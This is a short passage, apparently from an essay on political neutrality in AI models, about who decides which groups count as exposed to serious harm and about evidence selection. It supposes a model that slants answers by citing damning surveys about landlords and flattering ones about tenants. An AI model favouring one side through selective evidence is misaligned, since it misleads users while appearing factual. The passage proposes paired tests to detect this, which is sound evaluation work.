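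Political judgement can still enter in two places. First, someone has to decide which groups are exposed to serious harm, and people will disagree about the choice. A developer could reduce the disagreement by publishing its criteria and limiting them to things outsiders can check, such as recent attacks on the group. Second, the model chooses which evidence to offer. If it cited damning surveys about landlords and flattering ones about tenants, its answers would favour tenants even if nothing in them was invented, so the paired tests should compare the evidence in each answer as well as the refusals.
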